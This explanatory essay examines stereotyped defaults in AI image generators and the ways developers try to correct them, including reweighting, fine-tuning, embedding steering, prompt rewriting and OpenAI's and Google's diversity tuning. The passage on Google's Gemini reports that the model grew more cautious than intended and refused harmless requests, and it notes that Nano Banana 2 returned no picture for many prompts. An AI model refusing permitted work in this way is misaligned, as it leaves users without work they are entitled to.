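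| Pictures shown between the two rounds | White men chosen before | White men chosen after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion's financial managers | 32.4% | 38.2% | +5.8 points |
| Fractals | 28.4% | 27.3% | −1.1 points |

The difference between the two changes is about 7 points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1 to 13. The effect is probably real, but its size is very uncertain. Each set of three generated pictures was on screen for only 1.5 seconds, about as long as people look at a picture on a phone. The researchers don't know how long the effect lasts.

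Such effects aren't specific to AI. *Inclusive content reduces racial and gender biases* (2024) takes its title from the main result of three experiments with 1,800 people on stereotypical and counter-stereotypical media.

Telling people about stereotypes may not be enough to change their behaviour. *Stereotypes in artificial intelligence-generated content* found that people made fewer biased choices when they had less stereotypical content to choose from, but that awareness alone didn't stop them choosing harmless stereotypes. Awareness does seem to affect how people see AI, since participants in Ding and colleagues' study of 291 Americans trusted AI outputs less after seeing evidence of one model's biases.

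Several of the most serious harms that people fear would affect those depicted, and these experiments didn't measure them. A Bangladeshi participant in Qadri and colleagues' study feared that Bangladeshis growing up abroad would lose their cultural identity. AlDahoul and colleagues cite theories that narrow depictions can lower people's self-esteem and discourage them from certain careers. Their own experiments asked US residents to estimate percentages, which can't show whether generated pictures have these effects on Middle Eastern people. They also tested a broad region instead of a nationality, so the effect of a model's default depiction of Iranians, for example, is still unknown.

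### Poverty images in aid campaigns

Some aid organisations now use AI-generated pictures of poor people in their campaigns. In *The ethics of global health communication in the artificial intelligence era*, Alenichev, de Laat and colleagues (2025) call this "poverty porn 2.0", after an older term for pictures that exploit suffering to raise money. DESIblitz reports that Arsenii Alenichev, a researcher at the Institute of Tropical Medicine in Antwerp, has collected over 100 such images from social media campaigns against hunger and sexual violence. They include children huddled in muddy water and an African girl in a wedding dress with a tear on her face.

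In the Guardian article *AI-generated 'poverty porn' fake images being used by aid agencies*, Down (2025) gives cost and consent as the agencies' motives for using generated images. The campaign group Health Action International also mentions unprecedented cuts to aid funding, but is dismayed that the campaigns repeat old stereotypes. Consent is a serious argument for generated images because they can avoid the risk of exposing a real survivor of sexual violence in a photograph, but they can still demean the group they claim to show.

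The campaign pictures are poor evidence about defaults, because an organisation that asks for a picture of a starving child gets what it requested and then decides whether to publish it. *Why AI-generated ‘poverty porn’ fake images need to be stopped* (Benest, 2025) reports that many of the pictures are also for sale online with clear AI labels, so buyers know what they are getting. Sadki, writing from within the aid sector, therefore blames the organisations' colonial mindset and not the software. The pictures are also the strongest case against leaving everything to the user, because the people depicted may reject a picture that raises money for a charity.

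The models may still make better pictures harder to produce. *Artificial intelligence, real racism* describes Alenichev's attempts to generate a picture of Black African doctors helping poor and sick white children. The system refused at first. A complex prompt eventually produced the scene, but in later versions the doctor became white and the children Black. The article concludes that the system can't imagine reversed roles, which goes too far because the system had just drawn them. Like Bianchi and colleagues' early examples, this single case doesn't show how often the system fails.

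PetaPixel's *Aid Agencies Are Using AI Images Instead of Real Photos* (2025) describes AI images as rapidly replacing traditional photography of extreme poverty. Alenichev's collection shows that campaigns use AI images, but measuring replacement would require counting the campaigns that still use photographs. The effect of these images on viewers is also unmeasured. The experiments on beards and headscarves suggest that such images could raise people's estimates of how many Africans are starving. But aid campaigns used photographs of similar scenes long before image generators existed, so AI images would raise those estimates further only if they are more common or more extreme than the photographs they replace.

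## Attempts to change the default

Developers can try to change a default by altering the training data, training the model further on chosen pictures, adjusting the encoded prompt, or rewording the prompt. The last two methods take less computation because they don't require retraining the model, but the system has to make the right change for every prompt it receives.

### Rebalancing the data

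A developer can rebalance training data by adding pictures of whatever is scarce or by giving the existing ones more weight. Suppose a collection has 1,000 pictures captioned "Ethiopian", 950 of farmers and 50 of office workers. To give the two groups equal influence, training has to use each office picture 19 times as often as each farm picture. The cost is in variety. With weights $w_i$, the effective number of pictures is

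$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} = \frac{1{,}900^2}{950 \times 1^2 + 50 \times 19^2} = 190$$

The weighted collection therefore carries about as much information as 190 equally weighted pictures, and the model may learn to draw the same few office workers repeatedly. Adding new pictures avoids this problem, but someone has to find them.

A filter on DALL-E 2's training data cut the frequency of "woman" by 14%. Reweighting the remaining data reduced that cut to about 1%. OpenAI wanted only to stop the filtered model from being more biased than an unfiltered one, and did not try to correct the bias of the original data. The Decoder's *OpenAI aims to make DALL-E safer but runs into unexpected side effects* reports that the filter had removed about 5% of the training data, including many harmless pictures.

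For DALL·E 3, OpenAI loosened its broad filters for sexual and violent pictures and added narrower ones for the worst kinds, according to the *DALL·E 3 System Card*. This left more training data and reduced the model's bias against drawing women. It probably also left a larger number of mildly sexual or violent pictures in the data.

### Doctors, Indian doctors and Iranian doctors

Balancing the pictures for one prompt may not help when a user adds a nationality to it. Dehdashtian and colleagues measured how often three models drew a man for "doctor" alone and with each of two nationalities added.

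| Model | Doctor | Indian doctor | Iranian doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 93% | 97% | 98% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 78% | 98% | 100% |
| FLUX.1 | 93% | 100% | 100% |

Between Stable Diffusion 2 and 3, the share of men fell by 15 percentage points in pictures of doctors in general but rose slightly for Indian and Iranian doctors. Dehdashtian and colleagues suspect that the developers balanced the pictures of doctors after public criticism, but this is a guess. Whatever the cause, an improvement in the general case can fail to carry over to specific nationalities.

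Stable Diffusion 3 drew a man in 99.8% of its pictures of "an Iranian person", which makes the Iranian result less surprising. The Indian result is more informative. The model drew men for 78% of doctors and 78% of Indians. If men and women were otherwise equally likely and the two cues acted independently, their odds would multiply, from about 3.5 to 1 for each cue to about 12.6 to 1 for both, or 93% men. Two moderate skews can therefore produce a strong one without any special association between "Indian" and "doctor", although the actual figure was higher, at 98%.

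Dehdashtian and colleagues conclude that data balancing can't solve the problem because nobody can collect pictures for every combination of attributes. The 135 nationalities in *ViSAGe* and the 146 occupations in *Stable Bias* make 19,710 pairs. A hundred pictures of each sex for each pair would total about 3.9 million, a small share of a collection of two billion, but a hundred pictures of female accountants from Chad would be hard to find. Every further attribute, such as age or dress, multiplies the number of combinations.

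### Fine-tuning on pictures chosen by the people shown

Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a much smaller set of pictures. In community fine-tuning, people from the group shown take or choose the pictures and write the captions. The developer then trains the model on the captioned pictures, often adjusting only a small part of the network, and stops before the model starts to copy the pictures.

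Having residents add and caption photographs could work well against selective captioning. In the made-up collection used earlier, 50 of the 95 photographs captioned with a nationality showed traditional dress, although only 10% of the people wore it. If residents added 405 everyday photographs and captioned them all with the nationality, the share would fall to 50 in 500, the true 10%. Residents can also supply details that outsiders get wrong, such as Bengali script in pictures of Bangladesh's Language Day.

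The main risk of training on a small set of pictures is that it replaces one narrow default with another. A model trained for too long on a few hundred pictures may keep drawing the same faces and streets, and may get worse at unrelated prompts. The result also depends on who chooses the pictures. Upper-caste city dwellers could put together a varied and attractive set of pictures of India with no Dalits in it. In a convincing test, residents who had no part in the selection would compare the model's pictures from before and after training, including pictures of subjects missing from the set.

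Large developers also adjust their models after the main training. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) describes a plan to add more diverse examples at this stage to make the model's pictures of people more balanced. It doesn't specify who would choose the examples, and it gives no measurements of the effect because the work had not yet been done.

### Steering the encoded prompt

Embedding steering changes the numbers that the text encoder produces and leaves both the model and the visible prompt alone. *IMPLICIT-Bench* includes a test of this method on Qwen-Image. The program encodes one text that states the stereotype, $t_s$, and one that states its opposite, $t_a$, and adds a multiple of the difference to the encoded neutral prompt $e$:

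$$e' = e + \alpha\left(\text{Enc}(t_a) - \text{Enc}(t_s)\right)$$

The strength $\alpha$ was 2 in the main test. Suppose each text is encoded as two numbers, with "a man mover" at (3, 4), "a woman mover" at (1, 4) and "a mover" at (2.8, 4), close to "a man mover". Subtracting the man's encoding from the woman's gives (−2, 0). Adding this difference to the neutral prompt with a strength of 1 moves it to (0.8, 4), close to "a woman mover", while a strength of 2 moves it to (−1.2, 4), well past "a woman mover". Such an encoding may never have appeared in the generator's training, which could explain why strong steering often damages the rest of the scene.

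The choice of the two texts matters greatly. In one version, they were "a man mover helping with relocation" and the same sentence with "woman", so they differed only in gender. In another, a language model wrote freer descriptions, one of a strong man lifting boxes and the other of a confident woman directing a team. Subtracting one of these from the other also subtracts the lifting, and only 23% of the pictures made with such pairs still matched the original prompt.

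Steering in this form pushes every picture the same way. It can replace a set of male movers with a set of female ones, which removes the stereotype but adds no variety. To get a mixture, a service could steer a randomly chosen half of the pictures.

### Rewriting the prompt

Prompt revision can introduce stereotypes, but developers also use it to remove them. In the *IMPLICIT-Bench* test, Dai and colleagues gave a vision-language model a neutral prompt and told it to make the picture less stereotypical while keeping the subject and scene. For "a mover helping with relocation", it returned a longer description of a professional mover in work clothes, which did not address the mover's sex. When they also told it that the stereotype was a man and the opposite was a woman, it added "regardless of gender".

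To compare the remedies, they scored each picture from 0 to 5 for how strongly it showed the stereotype ($b_i$), and recorded whether it still matched the neutral prompt ($Y_i$, which is 1 or 0). The combined score is

$$S = 100 \times \text{mean}\left[Y_i\left(1 - \frac{b_i}{5}\right)\right]$$

A matching picture with a stereotype score of 2 earns 60 points. A picture of a different scene earns none, even if it is free of the stereotype.

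| Stereotype supplied | Remedy | Stereotype, 0–5 | Pictures matching the prompt | Combined score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | No remedy | 3.39 | 87.5% | 27.4 | – |
| None | Rewriting | 3.01 | 76.4% | 26.6 | −0.8 |
| Looked up | Rewriting | 2.85 | 77.1% | 30.3 | +2.9 |
| Looked up | Steering between two attributes | 2.56 | 69.3% | 29.1 | +1.8 |
| The prompt's own | Rewriting | 2.60 | 80.4% | 36.0 | +8.6 |
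| The prompt's own | Steering between two attributes | 2.18 | 71.0% | 35.3 | +7.9 |
| The prompt's own | Steering between two full prompts | 1.99 | 67.5% | 36.9 | +9.5 |

When given the right stereotype, rewriting and the best form of steering get similar combined scores. Steering weakens the stereotype more, but nearly a third of its pictures don't show what the user asked for, compared with a fifth for rewriting and an eighth with no remedy. The published figures imply that the average stereotype score also fell among the pictures that did match the request, from about 3.4 to 2.8 with rewriting and 2.3 with steering, so the improvement isn't just a side effect of drawing other scenes.

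The balance between the two goals depends partly on how the score is built. The score gives zero both to a fully stereotyped picture and to a picture of the wrong scene, though a user who asked for a mover might well prefer the stereotyped one. It also rates a set of pictures in which every mover is a woman above an even mix of men and women, so it can't detect a loss of variety.

### Finding the right stereotype

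A remedy in a real product would have to identify which stereotype a prompt evokes. The lookup version compared the prompt's embedding with every stereotype in the benchmark's database and used the closest match. The match was correct only 40% of the time, and the best improvement fell from 9.5 points to 2.9.

Even this result overstates how well the remedies work, because the database contained every prompt's stereotype. When Dai and colleagues removed that stereotype, so that the program had to use one from another prompt, none of the remedies worked better than doing nothing. The program found a stereotype about the same subject 45% of the time, but one with the same pair of attributes only 4% of the time. For an army commander, for example, the benchmark contrasted "intimidating" with "kind and compassionate", but the program retrieved "smartly dressed" and "scruffy appearance".

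The gains are also uncertain because the same model wrote the revised prompts and scored the pictures. Dai and colleagues rescored 297 of the scenes with a different model, InternVL3. Its scores also showed weaker stereotypes when the remedies had the right information, but no significant improvement in the combined score.

The lookup could work even worse for less documented nationalities. The benchmark's stereotypes mostly reflect American society, and the much broader *SeeGULL* list has only one visual stereotype each for about 30 groups. A service that relies on such lists can correct sombreros on Mexicans more easily than a default for a nationality the lists hardly cover.

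### OpenAI's hidden diversity instructions

Commercial services began correcting defaults in this way before researchers had tested it much. OpenAI announced a change to DALL-E 2 on 18 July 2022 (ForkLog, *OpenAI reduces bias and enhances safety in DALL-E 2*). According to OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2*, the new technique applied when a prompt described a person without specifying race or gender, such as "firefighter". The company wanted the pictures to reflect the diversity of the world's population more accurately. It said only that the technique worked "at the system level", not whether it added words to the prompt.

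In OpenAI's internal test, users were 12 times as likely after the change to say that the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds. OpenAI did not report the starting rate, so this could mean a rise from 1% to 12% or from 8% to 96%. It also gave no figures on whether the pictures still matched the prompts.

The instructions for DALL-E 3 became public. *DALL-E 3's system prompt reveals OpenAI's rules for generative image AI*, published by The Decoder, reproduces their wording. Under these rules, the prompt rewriter was not supposed to give everyone in a given occupation the same gender or race. It had to name such attributes explicitly and could use "diverse" only for groups of more than three people. It also had to leave the origins of fictional characters unchanged and keep the intent of the original prompt, so OpenAI evidently foresaw that the diversity rule could misfire.

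OpenAI's later figures suggest that these instructions had a limited effect. In March 2025, OpenAI compared DALL-E 3 with the image generator built into GPT-4o, using prompts such as "a happy person" and "a doctor" and 20 pictures per prompt. The last row of the table is from a separate test of prompts where it expected one particular answer.

| Measure | DALL-E 3 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 86% | 79% |
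| White people | 90% | 67% |
| Prompts that produced both sexes | 35% | 46% |
| Prompts that produced more than one race | 52% | 85% |
| Prompts with one expected answer, drawn as expected | 92% | 97% |

OpenAI didn't say whether DALL-E 3 was still working under the published instructions in this test. If it was, 90% of the people it drew were white despite a rule about occupations. For more than half of the prompts, all 20 of GPT-4o's pictures showed the same sex. A prompt that "produced both sexes" may have produced only one woman. If a model drew a woman in 5% of its pictures, a set of 20 would have about a 64% chance of including at least one ($1 - 0.95^{20}$).

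### Google's suspension of pictures of people

In early February 2024, Google added an image generator based on its Imagen 2 model to the Gemini app. Gizmodo's *Google Says It Got It Wrong Over Its AI Imagery* (2024) describes the public anger over pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and over Gemini's apparent refusal to draw white people. Google paused the app's ability to draw people on 22 February, as Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'* reports, and published its explanation the next day.

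In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024), Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president at Google, says that Google had tuned Gemini's image generator to show a range of people because its users live all over the world. He gives the example of someone who asks for football players and probably doesn't want to see only one ethnicity. He says the feature failed because the tuning didn't allow for prompts that clearly shouldn't produce a range, and because the model became far more cautious over time than Google intended and refused harmless requests.

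Raghavan doesn't say whether the tuning was extra training, hidden instructions or both. Either method could fail on historical prompts because a prompt that doesn't mention race can still imply it. Neither "a firefighter" nor "a Viking" mentions race, but the Viking's historical setting makes some races much more likely than others. A rule that checks only whether race is mentioned treats the two prompts alike. To get both right, the system has to take the setting into account before choosing what to vary.

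OpenAI's 2025 figures suggest that more variety doesn't have to make historical pictures less accurate. GPT-4o did better than DALL-E 3 on both variety and accuracy, and the test using prompts with an expected answer included "the founding fathers". The two systems differ in many ways, so the figures can't show which change helped.

Caution still has a drawback, since Nano Banana 2 returned no picture for many of the race prompts in *IMPLICIT-Bench*. In Balestri's January 2026 test, Gemini also did not produce the range of people that Google had wanted in 2024.

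### Why diversity rules do little for named nationalities

These rules vary race and gender when a prompt doesn't specify them. The prompt "an Ethiopian person" already names the group, so the rules could at most vary the person's gender. They would not change the village, the thin body or the worn clothes. Adding a different ethnicity at random could make the picture wrong, as it did for the Vikings.

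Rules that add diversity to prompts can spread a model's stereotyped default for a group. If a prompt rewriter changes ten of every hundred prompts for "a person" to "an Ethiopian person", users will see more Ethiopians, but the model will draw them the way it usually draws Ethiopians, so any stereotype in that default will appear more often.

OpenAI's long-term goal of tailoring the pictures for open prompts to the user's location carries a similar risk. A user in Addis Ababa who asked for "a person" would then often get an Ethiopian, an improvement on a default that resembles Americans. But if the system did this by treating the prompt as "an Ethiopian person", Ethiopians would start to see the stereotype even when they hadn't named their country.

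OpenAI's tests wouldn't reveal what clothing or homes the model depicts for "an Indian person". The expected-answer test does include the prompt "A stereotypical Indian person", but that prompt asks for a stereotype, so the test reasonably counts a change of race as an error.

A prompt rewriter could try to change a group's default depiction by varying other attributes. Basu and colleagues did this successfully by hand for affluence in India, but they knew which attribute to vary. An automatic rewriter would have to identify the attribute for each country and decide how often each level of it should appear.

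### What the companies publish about current models

OpenAI's reports on its 2026 image models contain no figures on who appears in the pictures. The *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0, dated 21 April, covers realistic fakes, policy violations, biological risks and watermarks. The *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026), dated 8 September, follows much the same plan and breaks the safety tests down by subject, including sexual content, violence and hate. In the hate category, 0.36% of prompts designed to produce forbidden pictures succeeded, but this rate does not measure how often the model defaults to stereotypes. OpenAI names only broad sources of training data, such as the public internet, partners and users.

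Google publishes more about its process than about its results. Its *Imagen 4 Model Card* reports that specialised teams outside the development team evaluated representation. For Nano Banana 2, Google DeepMind mentions adversarial testing and evaluations of representation.

The model's card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026), lists data filtering, fine-tuning and learning from human feedback among the safety measures. It gives detailed scores for visual quality, infographics and editing, but none for representation. The only measure of diversity it mentions is for the style of images that aren't meant to look natural. It does recommend the model for "historically accurate scenes". Google has since released Nano Banana 2.1, whose card is dated 6 October 2026 in Google DeepMind's *Model cards*.

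The March 2025 comparison remains the most detailed account either company has given of its defaults, and it covers a model that OpenAI has since replaced several times. Both companies may well run tests they don't publish.
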